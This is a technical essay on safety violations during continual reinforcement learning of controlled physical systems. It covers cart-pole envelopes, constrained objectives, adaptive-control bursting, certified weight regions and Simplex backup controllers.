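# Safety violations during continual learning of controlled systems

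## Episodes, safety limits and what counts as a violation

A controller, such as a thermostat or the balance system of a walking robot, measures the state of a machine and chooses what the machine does next. In most machines, the rule that turns measurements into actions does not change after engineers set it, so a safety assessment of that rule holds as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Under continual learning, the controller keeps training across successive runs, so the rule changes slightly over time. A fault that testers found at the start may persist, disappear or return, and a new one may appear in a situation that the controller used to handle.

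The usual small example is the cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top that falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. The cart and pole together are the *plant*, the physical or simulated system that the controller controls. Its *state* consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* is a horizontal push on the cart, and the *policy* is the rule that maps each state to a push. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, simulate a 0.94 kg cart with a 0.23 kg pole and let the policy act thirty times a second. An *episode* is one run of bounded length, in their case at most 1,500 steps, or 50 seconds. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in a run. A *phase plot* shows the trajectory with state variables on the axes, such as angle and angular velocity, and leaves out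 time.

They write the behaviour of a plant as

s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·a(k) + f(s(k), a(k)),

where s(k) is the state at step k and a(k) the action. Engineers know the matrices A and B from physics. The term f collects everything their model leaves out, such as friction that nobody measured.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. After every action the algorithm receives a number, the reward, which the designer has defined to be high when things go well (the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre). The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and an update is a small change to its weights. Safety limits affect learning only if the designer includes them. The algorithm also has to try some bad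 actions to learn that they are bad.

### Limits, envelopes and invariance

For the cart-pole, Cao and colleagues require the cart to stay within 0.9 m of the centre of the track and the pole to stay within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright. A table in their appendix swaps the two figures, but the design calculations use them as given here. The states that satisfy every limit form the *safety set*.

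Membership of the safety set is a weak kind of reassurance. Take a cart 0.88 m from the centre, rolling outward at 3 m/s. It breaks no limit, yet it covers 10 cm between one push and the next and the limit is 2 cm away, so no policy can save it. Designers therefore work with a smaller region inside the safety set, the *safety envelope*, made up of the states s with

s′Ps ≤ 1.

P is a square matrix that the designer computes, s′ is the state written as a row, and the product is a single number. It is zero when the plant is balanced at the centre and grows as the state moves away. The states where it equals 1 form an ellipsoid. Because P also combines position with velocity, the ellipsoid is tilted and the product depends on the direction of motion. With the P that Cao and colleagues give for the cart-pole, the product is about 1.05 for a motionless cart 0.28 m off centre with its pole upright,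 which is just outside the envelope. If the same cart is rolling back toward the centre at 0.47 m/s, the product is about 0.14, well inside the envelope.

That motionless cart is well within the 0.9 m limit. The plant can therefore leave the envelope without breaking a safety limit, so the two events need separate counts. Cao and colleagues use the stricter standard, calling the plant safe only if every trajectory that starts in the envelope stays in it for all time. A set with this property is *invariant* under the policy.

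Invariance is a much stronger claim than one safe run. A run starts from one state, has one set of disturbances and stops after 50 seconds, whereas invariance covers every starting state in the set and has no time limit. Proving it requires showing that from any state in the set, the next state is also in the set, since the same argument then applies at every later step. But the proof applies to one policy and needs some assumption about the unknown term f. Each update replaces the policy, so a proof for the old policy does not by itself establish invariance under the new one.

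### Hard and soft constraints

A *hard constraint* is a limit that no state on any trajectory may exceed. A *soft constraint* limits an average or expected cost, which individual runs may exceed. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses the soft kind, in the form of a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward, c is a cost for unsafe behaviour, d is the budget for that cost, and E is an average over the runs the policy produces.

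A policy can commit long violations in a few episodes and still count as safe on average. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated benchmark tasks, call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Suppose that each step beyond a safety limit costs 1. A policy that exceeds the limit for 300 steps in each of 8 episodes, and never in the other 120, averages under 19 and passes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, put a coffee mug between a simulated robot arm and its goal and set the cost equal to the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. The episode continues after the mug falls, and in principle the arm can stand it up again and bring the cost down, although the coffee would already have spilled. This is still a reasonable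 way to study trade-offs between safety and task success, which is their purpose.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter formulation, in which the total cost of a run must stay under the threshold with probability 1. Several good runs then can't offset a bad one, but some violation within a run is still allowed unless the threshold is zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects another stricter formulation, which sets a limit on every step even while the policy trains, with applications such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

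For many purposes the useful number is the *violation probability*, the chance that one run of a fixed policy breaks a safety limit when starts and disturbances follow a stated distribution. An average cost does not give this probability directly, but the right choice of cost can bound it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cost of an unsafe state at 1 − δ/(T+1) and that of a safe state at −δ/(T+1), for a run of T+1 states. The total cost of a run is then the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ. Every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe state, so the violation probability is also at most δ. This bound holds exactly without discounting and approximately with it.

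The reverse does not hold, because a policy that rarely violates the limit may stay unsafe for many steps when it does. A policy that is unsafe for fifty steps in one run out of every hundred has a violation probability of 1 per cent but averages half an unsafe step per run. With δ = 0.01, it meets the probability limit but exceeds the cost limit by a factor of fifty.

### Two settings that share a name

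Researchers use "continual learning" for two rather different situations.

In single-plant continual learning, a policy trained in a simulator continues training on the plant where it will work. The motive is the difference between simulator and reality, which the literature calls the Sim2Real gap. Falls in simulation do no damage, but the simulator's version of f is not the real one. Developers try to cover the difference by randomly varying friction, forces and delays during training, though this can still miss what the plant does. Cao and colleagues deliberately create such a mismatch by using a second simulation as the "real" cart-pole, with friction outside the range the policy trained on. They also use a physical four-legged robot, with a commanded speed of 0.35 m/s instead of the simulator's 0.6 m/s. Training on the plant supplies the missing data, but it also puts an unfinished policy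 in control.

In task-sequence continual learning, the task or the dynamics change during training. Coursey and colleagues train a simulated two-legged runner that loses its back leg, regains it, later loses the front one, and so on. A change comes every million steps, while the speed limit stays at about 3.2 m/s. They require the policy to stay within the cost limits of the current task and of every task it has already trained on. The typical danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new.

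I would be wary of carrying results from one setting to the other.

Coursey and colleagues tell their agents when the task changes, which a robot on a real floor would not be told if the friction changed.

### The system and the learner

Single-plant designs often pair the *learner*, the part of the controller still in training, with a separate, simpler *backup controller*. The backup takes over when the state nears a limit and hands control back once the state has returned to a safer region. Asking whether "the controller" is safe is then ambiguous, because the whole system may be safe even if the learned policy is not.

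In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) define safety separately for the learner's policy and the backup. They shrink all the safety limits by a common factor to get an inner region. The learner's policy counts as safe if, acting alone from any start in the inner region, it keeps the state there for all time using admissible actions. When the state enters the strip between the inner region and the real limits, the backup must keep it within those limits and return it to the inner region by the end of the backup's turn. The strip allows for delays in sensing, computation and motors.

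By these definitions, a system can go a hundred episodes without breaking a limit even if the learner fails its own test in every one. An intervention shows only that the learner let the state reach the edge of the inner region. Without the backup, the state might have turned back before the limit or crossed it. To find out which, Mao and colleagues switch the backup off in episodes 1 and 20 on a physical four-legged robot, and in episodes 5 and 50 on a cart-pole. They also track how often the backup is active, which is a less risky but more indirect indicator.

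### Patterns over successive episodes

A record that covers several updates can contain any of the following, and often a mixture.

| Pattern | Under an earlier policy | Under a later policy | On the cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persisting violation | Breaks a limit | Still breaks it | The cart passes 0.9 m in episode 1 and again in episode 10 |
| Disappearing violation | Breaks a limit | Stays within it | The cart passes 0.9 m in episode 1 but not in episode 10 |
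| Emerging violation | Stays within the limits | Breaks one under the same conditions | The pole stays up in episode 1 and tips past 0.8 rad in episode 10 |
| Returning violation | Breaks a limit, then stops doing so | Breaks it again | The cart passes 0.9 m in episodes 1 and 10 but not in episode 5 |
| Violation prevented by the backup | The learner would break a limit; the backup steps in | The same | The cart never passes 0.9 m, but only because the backup turns it round |

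All five labels depend on comparing episodes under the same conditions. If episode 10 starts with the pole leaning further than it did in episode 1, a fall in episode 10 may be due to an old weakness that no one had tested. Calling the fall emerging requires evidence that the earlier policy could handle the same start and the same disturbances, ideally from tests on a saved copy of that policy. The label in the last row also requires evidence, either from a run without the backup or from a model of the plant good enough to predict such a run.

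### Violations in training and violations by the final policy

A count of violations during training covers many successive policies, most of them since replaced. It also includes the effects of the random variation that many algorithms add to their actions to explore. Testing the final policy means freezing one set of weights and running it repeatedly. Coursey and colleagues measure safety during training, summing costs and dividing by the number of visits to each task. Tomilin and colleagues base their main scores on tests of the final policy and report violations during training separately.

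A method that produces a safe final policy may still be unsafe during training, and the reverse can also happen. In the experiments of *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), model-free methods struggled to stay safe during training, regardless of how safe their final policies were. The paper's own model-based method broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes. With a backup controller, a learner may finish training without a violation and still not be reliably safe on its own.

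Total violation counts also hide differences in severity. A cart that exceeds its limit for a single step on ten occasions has the same count as one that stays beyond it for ten steps in a row, but the second is more likely to have left the track. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes a measure based on the longest run of consecutive costly steps.

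When learning on a plant never stops, there is no final policy to test, and every training violation happens while the plant is in service. Testers can instead save copies of the policy as it learns. Cao and colleagues save the policy after two, three, four and five episodes of continual learning and run each copy from chosen starting states. These tests only show how the policy behaves at those points, so finding out what went wrong between them requires the log of the training episodes.

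## When a policy update preserves safety: the theory

A theorem about updates can establish that the next policy will be safe before anyone runs it, which tests on saved copies of a policy can't do. Control engineers have worked on such theorems since the 1970s, at first for controllers with a few adjustable parameters and more recently for neural networks. All of these theorems depend on assumptions about the plant that can stop holding while it is in service.

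### Why a higher reward can bring a new violation

Take the simplest kind of policy, in which the action is a matrix F times the state. The plant then follows

s(k+1) = (A + BF)·s(k) + f(s(k), a(k)).

If an update changes F by an amount D, the next state changes by B·D·s(k), plus whatever the new action does to f. This happens in almost every state, including those the plant has not visited recently. Neural networks behave similarly, since a single weight affects the action in many states. The algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the actions in its recent data, but the same adjustment alters actions in other states, where it has no data to check whether the change helps. The new policy may then steer the plant into those states.

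The learning objective does little to prevent this because it is an average over runs. An update that earns one extra point in every run but loses 50 points in one run out of a hundred still raises the expected return by half a point.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured the effect in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the policy has to cross a lake without stepping into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. They trained a policy on one layout until it was safe, continued training on a second layout, and then tested the result on the first. They counted safe runs and also examined every state in which at least one available action could cause a violation on the next step, which they call a safety-critical state.

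After ordinary further training, the Frozen Lake policy still chose a safe action in 88 per cent of the critical states, but only 10 per cent of its runs were safe because the few states where it chose unsafely were on its path. In Poisoned Apple, the policy chose safely in 93 per cent of the critical states and all of its test runs were safe. The update had introduced unsafe choices here too, but the runs never reached the states where the policy made them, so a tester who looked only at trajectories would have found nothing wrong.

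### Adaptive control and the long quiet period

An adaptive controller keeps the form of its policy fixed and adjusts a few gains while the plant runs. Theorists proved in the 1970s that such controllers approach optimal performance on linear plants with unknown parameters. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) recounts later reports that the algorithms performed poorly with unmodelled dynamics, meaning plant behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), the original proofs for one common design assume that the designer knows the plant's delay, an upper limit on the order of its equations, and the direction in which an action first moves the output.

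The best-known counterexample comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The designer believes that the output x obeys a first-order equation, which for the true parameter values is

dx/dt = −x + 2u,

where u is the control action. In fact the plant receives v instead of u, and v follows u through a fast lag:

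v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u.

The lag has a time constant of about 0.07 seconds, against one second for the plant itself, so ignoring it looks reasonable. The controller sets u = c·r − g·y, where r is the command, y is the measured output, and c and g are the two gains that adapt. With e for the difference between the measured output and the response the designer wants, and λ for the speed of adaptation, the update rule is

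dc/dt = −λ·e·r,  dg/dt = λ·e·y.

If the command is held constant at 2, the settled output equals the command whenever c = g + ½. The gains g = 1 and c = 1.5 give perfect tracking, but so do g = 10 and c = 10.5, so the measurements give no reason to prefer either pair.

Adding a small sinusoidal disturbance n to the measurement makes the measured output about 2 + n and the error about n, so their product is about 2n + n². The 2n term averages to zero, but n² is never negative. As a result, the gain g slowly increases, and c rises with it because any average tracking error pushes c back toward the line c = g + ½. Meanwhile, the output stays near 2 with a slight ripple.

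A standard stability calculation shows that, with the lag included, the loop is stable only while g stays below about 17. Beyond that, oscillations at about 16 radians per second grow without limit. Rohrs and colleagues saw this in simulation, where the output settled near the command, stayed there, and eventually diverged. Without the lag, the loop would have been stable for every positive g and the drift would not have destabilised it.

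*Adaptive Systems, Lack of Persistency of Excitation and Bursting Phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) explains why this kind of problem can come and go. Signals are *persistently exciting* if, in every time window of some fixed length, they vary enough to determine all the adapted parameters. A constant command is not persistently exciting, because it determines only the difference between c and g. The parameters can then drift in the direction that the data don't constrain, until the loop becomes unstable. The instability produces large, varied signals that supply the missing information. The gains return to reasonable values, the plant settles, and the drift begins again. Engineers call these episodes of instability *bursts*.

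This mechanism can make violations return when a controller learns over successive episodes. Resetting the plant between episodes does not reset the gains, so their drift carries over to the next episode. The time until the next burst depends on the rate of drift, and a long run of episodes without a burst may only mean that the gains have not yet reached the stability limit. Plots of the state would show very little during that time, but a log of g would show a steady climb.

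It is less certain how far the lesson extends to neural networks. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares unmodelled dynamics with unseen data in machine learning. Recent data might also leave far more parameter directions undetermined in a network than in a two-gain controller. But this is an analogy, and bursting in the strict sense depends on a particular feedback between gains and signals.

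#### Limits on the gains

One remedy is to stop the gains from drifting too far. Many of the answers to Rohrs in the 1980s and 1990s held only near a particular operating point or needed a persistently exciting command. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) presents an algorithm that updates the gain as usual in the middle of its range, slows any outward movement near the edge, and never lets the gain pass a cap. The paper proves that all signals then stay bounded under any bounded command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs example.

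The cap has to be high enough to control every plant the designer considers possible and low enough to keep the loop stable despite the lag. For a plant dx/dt = ax + v with a anywhere between −1 and 1, a desired response with a rate of 3, and the lag from the Rohrs example, these conditions put the cap above 4 and below about 26. Calculating the upper figure requires some knowledge of the lag, which the designer had left out of the model.

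Boundedness is also a weaker property than safety. A bounded tracking error stays below some finite number, which in the proof depends on the initial error, the size of the command and the speed of adaptation. That number may be well above what the safety limits allow.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends this line of work to general nonlinear plants. It allows a neglected term of size at most

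δ·(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖),

where Y and U collect recent outputs and actions, and proves stability as long as δ stays below a threshold δ₀. A remark in the paper concerns neural-network models. A larger network may fit the plant better, which makes the neglected term smaller, but it may also react more sharply to small changes in its input, and this can lower δ₀. So a better model does not automatically give a safer controller. How the threshold depends on the network's architecture is still an open problem.

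### A one-step condition for the safety envelope

Adaptive control theory mostly concerns stability, but keeping a plant inside a stated envelope requires a condition that refers to the envelope itself. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023) builds such a condition into the reward.

Their policy adds two actions together. One is F·s, a linear action that engineers compute from the known matrices A and B. The other comes from a neural network. If the network contributed nothing and the linear model were exact, the next state would be Ā·s with Ā = A + BF. The envelope is the set where s′Ps ≤ 1, so the designers define

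H = Ā′PĀ,

which makes s′Hs the value that s′Ps would have on the next step in that ideal case. They choose F and P so that H is smaller than αP for some α between 0 and 1, in the sense that s′Hs < α·s′Ps for every nonzero s. The linear controller on its own would then shrink s′Ps by at least the factor α at each step.

The safety part of the reward is

r = s′Hs − s(next)′P s(next).

The reward compares the ideal next value with the actual one. A reward of zero means the plant did as well as the linear model predicted, and a negative reward means the network's action and the unmodelled term f together left the plant further out than predicted.

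Suppose that r ≥ α − 1 on a given step. Rearranging the definition of r gives

s(next)′P s(next) = s′Hs − r ≤ s′Hs + 1 − α ≤ α·s′Ps + 1 − α.

If the current state is in the envelope, s′Ps is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most α + 1 − α = 1. Therefore, the next state is in the envelope too. If the inequality holds on every later step, the state never leaves.

Write m for the margin 1 − s′Ps, which is zero on the boundary. The same calculation shows that

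m(next) ≥ α·m.

With α = 0.9, a margin of 0.5 is still at least 0.45 after one step and at least 0.405 after two. The plant may approach the boundary, but each step removes at most a tenth of the remaining margin.

The network and the unmodelled term can together increase s′Ps by as much as 1 − α on each step. A smaller α therefore allows larger errors, but it requires a more forceful linear controller. With α = 0.5, the controller has to halve s′Ps every step, which requires strong pushes for a cart-pole with thirty actions a second. With α = 0.99, it only has to reduce s′Ps by 1 per cent, but the allowance for errors falls to 0.01.

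Finding suitable matrices is a routine computation. With Q as the inverse of P and R = FQ, the requirement that H be smaller than αP becomes the requirement that the block matrix

[ αQ, QA′ + R′B′ ; AQ + BR, Q ]

be positive definite. The unknowns Q and R enter it linearly, so standard software can search for the largest envelope that satisfies this requirement and also fits inside the safety set.

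#### One path against every state

Cao and colleagues use the same reward for the learner in their continual-learning work, but a rising reward is not necessarily progress toward a proof. The condition r ≥ α − 1 must hold at every state the plant can reach from the envelope, whereas training maximises a discounted average. An update can raise that average while r falls below α − 1 at a state that rarely occurs. The full reward also contains a term for performance, such as saving energy, so the total may rise because the plant uses less power, even though the safety term has fallen.

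A trajectory tests the inequality only at the states it visits. A 50-second run of the cart-pole checks at most 1,500 states, while a grid with 50 values for each of the four state variables has 6.25 million points, and the inequality could still fail between grid points. The function f may also depend on variables outside the state, such as the temperature of a bearing, in which case the inequality could hold at a state on one visit and fail there on the next.

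The condition is also stricter than necessary. From the centre, where s′Ps = 0, it lets s′Ps rise to at most 1 − α, although any value up to 1 would still be inside the envelope. A step with r < α − 1 is therefore a warning that the safety argument no longer applies, but the plant may still be inside the envelope.

If the plant changes, F, P and H keep their mathematical properties because they depend only on the engineers' A and B. The change alters f, and therefore the actual next state, so one needs new measurements or a bound on the change to determine whether r ≥ α − 1 still holds.

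### Safe sets that grow from completed runs

Other methods restrict the update itself. Several maintain a *safe set* of states from which they can guarantee safety. Like the envelope, this set lies inside the safety set.

Learning model predictive control builds its safe set from past runs. In ordinary model predictive control, the controller uses a model at each step to plan the next N actions, keeps the predicted states within the limits, applies the first action and then plans again. This can fail because the plan may end in a state that is within the limits but from which the plant cannot avoid a violation.

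*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2018) deals with this by storing every state from earlier successful runs, along with the action that followed and the cost of finishing from there. Each new plan must end in a stored state. The controller can continue from there because the stored action leads to the next stored state, and so on to the goal.

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the controller has a valid plan ending in a stored state z. After it applies the first action, it can drop that action from the plan and append the action it recorded at z. The result is another valid plan that ends in a stored state, so the controller always has a valid plan. When a run finishes, the controller adds the run's states to the safe set, so the set never shrinks. The cost also never rises from one run to the next.

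The argument holds only if a first run has succeeded, the model is exact and has no random disturbances, and every run starts from the same state. It stops working when the plant changes. If the track has become more slippery, the action recorded at z may no longer lead to the next stored state, in which case the appended step fails. Versions of the method for bounded disturbances leave a margin around the stored states, which protects against changes smaller than the bound.

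#### Safety under every model that fits the data

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, do not require an exact model. They start with a set U₀ of candidate dynamics that contains the true one. U_k is the set of candidates that agree with all of the first k observed trajectories. A starting state is in the safe set if the plant would stay within the limits for T steps under every candidate in U_k. Each new trajectory can remove candidates but not add them, so the safe set never shrinks.

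For example, suppose a plant has one state variable that follows x(next) = a·x, where a is unknown but lies between 0.5 and 2, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The starting states that are safe for one step under every possible value of a are those with |x| ≤ 0.5. If a run then goes from 0.5 to 0.6, we learn that a = 1.2, and the safe starting states extend to |x| ≤ 0.83.

For linear plants with n state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that when T = 1, at most n such trajectories either identify the plant safely or show that no safe procedure exists. For an unlimited horizon, a single trajectory is generally enough, assuming all the candidates are stable to begin with.

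Both halves of the framework assume fixed dynamics. If a in the example later rises to 1.5, a state that starts at 0.8 moves to 1.2, well beyond the limit, even though the method had certified that start. A policy update causes the same problem, because the basic formulation describes a plant under a fixed policy. Data from the old closed loop apply to the new one only if the model separates the effect of the plant from the effect of the action. Ahmadi and colleagues treat that case for some linear plants.

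#### Gaussian-process models

A designer who cannot list a small set of candidates can use a statistical model instead. A *Gaussian process* predicts a value at every state, with a standard deviation that is small near past data and large far from them. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses one to model the part of the dynamics that the engineers' equations miss.

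They also need a *Lyapunov function*, a function v(s) that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, such as s′Ps. If v decreases on every step from every state with v(s) ≤ c, then that region is invariant. Their algorithm looks for the largest such c. For each state on a grid, it takes the range of next states that are plausible under the Gaussian process and checks that v decreases by a sufficient margin even in the worst case. The margin depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the dynamics and the policy can vary between grid points. It allows a finite number of checks to cover a continuous region, apart from a small neighbourhood of the target.

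At each update, the algorithm chooses a policy that passes the check. It then collects data only at points in the certified region from which the next state is sure to stay inside, preferring points where the model is uncertain. The new data narrow the plausible ranges, so the region can expand.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the plausible ranges at all states and after all updates. If they do, every update is safe, so the chance of failure does not add up from one update to the next. The method requires an initial safe policy, a suitable Lyapunov function, limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy vary, and a true error term that is smooth in the way the Gaussian process assumes. The grid can also become very large, since ten values for each of twelve state variables make a trillion points.

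The probability δ applies only to a plant that does not change. If the plant's friction changes, old measurements still keep the model's standard deviation small, so its predictions can be wrong despite their low estimated uncertainty. The review *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) groups this approach with others that stay in familiar regions of the state space. That can work if the change leaves some region unaffected, but a slow change that eventually affects the whole state space removes the protection.

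### Filtering each action

A barrier-function filter leaves the learner free to update in any way and checks the actions afterwards. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive on the region to protect and negative outside it. At each step, the filter applies the action closest to the learner's choice that satisfies

h(s(next)) ≥ α·h(s),

with α between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it stays there.

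For the envelope, the natural choice is h(s) = 1 − s′Ps, the margin m from the one-step condition. The inequality is then the one that followed from r ≥ α − 1. The reward-based design gives a policy a better score for larger r, but r may still be below α − 1 in some states. The filter imposes the inequality on every action. The linear action F·s always satisfies the inequality on the linear model, so the filter has at least one action available as long as the actuator is strong enough to deliver F·s. A filter corrects individual actions, whereas a backup controller takes over for a period.

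As long as the filter's predictions are good, the guarantee holds after any policy update, because it applies to the system and does not depend on the learned policy. But Anisimov and colleagues object that such methods can mask the forgetting of safe behaviour. This forgetting would show only in the size and frequency of the filter's corrections.

The filter depends on a prediction of the next state. Suppose that the prediction overestimates h by up to ε on every step. The actual margin then satisfies only

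m(next) ≥ α·m − ε,

and repeated errors can bring it down toward −ε/(1 − α). With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, that is −0.5, so s′Ps can reach 1.5 although each single error was small. A designer who knows ε can add it to the right-hand side of the filter's inequality and restore the guarantee, at the price of a more cautious plant.

The same inequality explains why a filter may help after a violation. When m is negative, m(next) ≥ α·m moves it back toward zero, provided an available action can satisfy the inequality from that state. Ohnishi and colleagues (2019) combine barrier functions with a model that adapts as the plant changes, and Tomashevskiy describes their method as recovering safety after violations. A plant can recover from briefly crossing a cautious safety limit, but a collision may destroy it before it can recover.

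### Keeping the weights in a certified region

Certified-region methods restrict the learned policy so that every version of it is safe on its own, whereas a filter needs to run for as long as the plant does. The idea comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which covers machine-learning models in general and how harmless-looking updates can degrade them. Anisimov and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning in SafeAdapt, which they tested on the two grid worlds.

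SafeAdapt starts with a policy that is safe on the original task and a rule that labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. For example, the rule might label moving toward an adjacent hole as unsafe. The algorithm uses this rule to list every safety-critical state and the safe actions in each.

The algorithm then searches for a box around the current weights, with an upper and a lower limit for each weight, such that every combination of weights in the box gives a safe policy. To verify a box, it feeds ranges through the network instead of single numbers to get guaranteed bounds on the outputs. After each ordinary step of further training, it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

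The verification needs a smooth measure of safety. The network assigns a probability to each action, and in use the controller takes the most probable one. The obvious measure, the total probability of the safe actions, can therefore increase even when an update makes the controller unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with two safe actions and one unsafe action. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the unsafe one, the total is 0.60 and the controller acts safely. An update to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the total to 0.61, but the unsafe action is now the most probable.

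They avoid the problem by requiring that the probabilities of a state's M safe actions add up to more than M/(M + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions the threshold is two thirds, so neither policy in the example would pass, although one of them was safe.

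Their theorem covers every update as long as the weights stay in the box, with no need to test each new policy. It has four assumptions:

- States and actions are finite in number, so that the algorithm can list them.
- Every safety-critical state offers at least one safe action.
- The original policy passes the threshold in all of those states.
- In use, the controller always takes the most probable action.

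The second assumption is harder to meet for a machine with momentum. The cart that is 0.88 m from the centre and rolling outward at 3 m/s has no safe action left. The designer would also have to label as unsafe the earlier actions that led to such a state, which requires predicting several steps ahead. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving those labels from a separate safety analysis in future work.

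Over ten training runs, SafeAdapt kept every critical state safe in both grid worlds and performed as well on the new layouts as unrestricted training did. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights without forbidding them, left 94 per cent of critical states and 60 per cent of runs safe on the original Frozen Lake layout. SafeAdapt stayed safe on the original Poisoned Apple layout, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. On larger Frozen Lake layouts, up to eight squares by eight, it stayed safe on the old task but lost a little performance on the new one.

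The certificate covers only the original task. If the holes move, the policy will still avoid the old ones, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will avoid the new ones. The certificate is therefore useful for a sequence of tasks in which old conditions come back. It is of limited use for a single plant whose friction has changed, because it guarantees good behaviour only under the old friction.

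*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, presents a related method called CertAlign, which restricts updates so that the policy provably keeps its behaviour on the original task. They report that in their 2026 experiments, on Frozen Lake and a simulated landing craft called Lunar Lander, only CertAlign preserved this behaviour both in theory and in practice. Lunar Lander is closer to physical control because position and velocity vary continuously, so no algorithm can list all their values. However, CertAlign also preserves faults in the original behaviour, so a safety violation in the original policy may well remain after the update.

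### When the plant changes along with the policy

Most of these guarantees assume a fixed plant, or one that changes within known bounds. Tomashevskiy's review compares eleven methods for changing conditions and sorts them by how the controller responds to a change. It leaves out catastrophic forgetting, so it complements the work on certified regions.

| Type of adaptation | Response to a change | What the designer typically has to assume or supply |
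|---|---|---|
| Passive | Stay where the old data still apply | A region that the change does not affect |
| Reactive | Update the policy cautiously as new data arrive | Slow change, or a limit on its total amount |
| Quick | Work out from recent data which kind of environment this is | Earlier environments that resemble the new one |
| Proactive | Forecast the next environment | A regular pattern in the changes, and the unsafe states of each task |

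Reactive methods define safety in different ways. Chandak and colleagues (2020) use linear regression on past episodes to forecast how well candidate policies will perform in future ones, and switch policies only when an improvement is likely. They consider a switch safe if performance does not drop, which places no limit on a cart's position. Ding and Lavaei (2023) use a separate safety cost, but they limit only its expected total and assume that the designer knows how much the conditions can vary.

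Tomashevskiy concludes that only two of the methods offer hard guarantees, and his tables list even those as probabilistic limits on each state. One is a filter by Carr and colleagues (2023) for plants whose state the controller can't fully observe. The other is a method by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that blocks actions leading toward unsafe states. Both require specifying in advance what to avoid, and Yuan and colleagues' method requires this for every task. Tomashevskiy is somewhat less strict in his review's discussion of passive methods, which he credits with hard guarantees as long as some familiar region remains. All these guarantees depend on knowledge that a designer may not have after the plant has changed.

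Most of the methods also assume that the relevant functions vary smoothly, with a bounded slope. Tomashevskiy argues that this limits the methods to slow changes. Gradual wear in a motor might satisfy the assumption, but a broken leg on a walking robot would not.

The safety limits may also have to change. In Tomashevskiy's example, a car has a fixed speed limit of 40 miles per hour, which may be dangerously slow on a highway and far too fast off the road. A controller could always satisfy its original constraint and still be unsafe. He also found no method that treats the time needed to adapt as a safety constraint, although a car that takes too long to adjust to an icy road may crash before its new policy is ready.

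## Guarantees from a backup controller

A backup controller only has to keep the plant within its limits, even if it does the task poorly. Because it does not learn, its safety proof remains valid when the policy changes.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, which engineers call *Simplex*. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant most of the time. A simple, verified controller stands by, and a monitor switches to it when the state gets too close to a limit. Engineers have to trust only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, so the complex controller can be a neural network whose weights change every second.

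The safety argument requires a set of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe, and a monitor that switches to the backup while the state is still in that set. Because the monitor checks the state only at intervals, the learner must have no available action that can carry the plant out of the set between checks.

### The SeC-Learning Machine

Cao and colleagues built their 2024 system, the SeC-Learning Machine (for "Simplex-enabled safe continual learning"), on this principle. At every step the monitor computes s′Ps, which equals 1 at the edge of the safety envelope. The learner acts while this value is below a threshold ε < 1. When the value reaches ε, the backup takes control for a fixed number of steps τ, the *dwell time*. On the cart-pole they use ε = 0.6 and τ = 10 steps, or a third of a second.

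The learner's linear action F·s is based on a model in which the pole is nearly upright. The backup uses a better model of the plant, with matrices A(s) and B(s) that depend on the current angle and angular velocity. The backup keeps recomputing its gains while the learner is in control, so that an action is ready when the switch comes.

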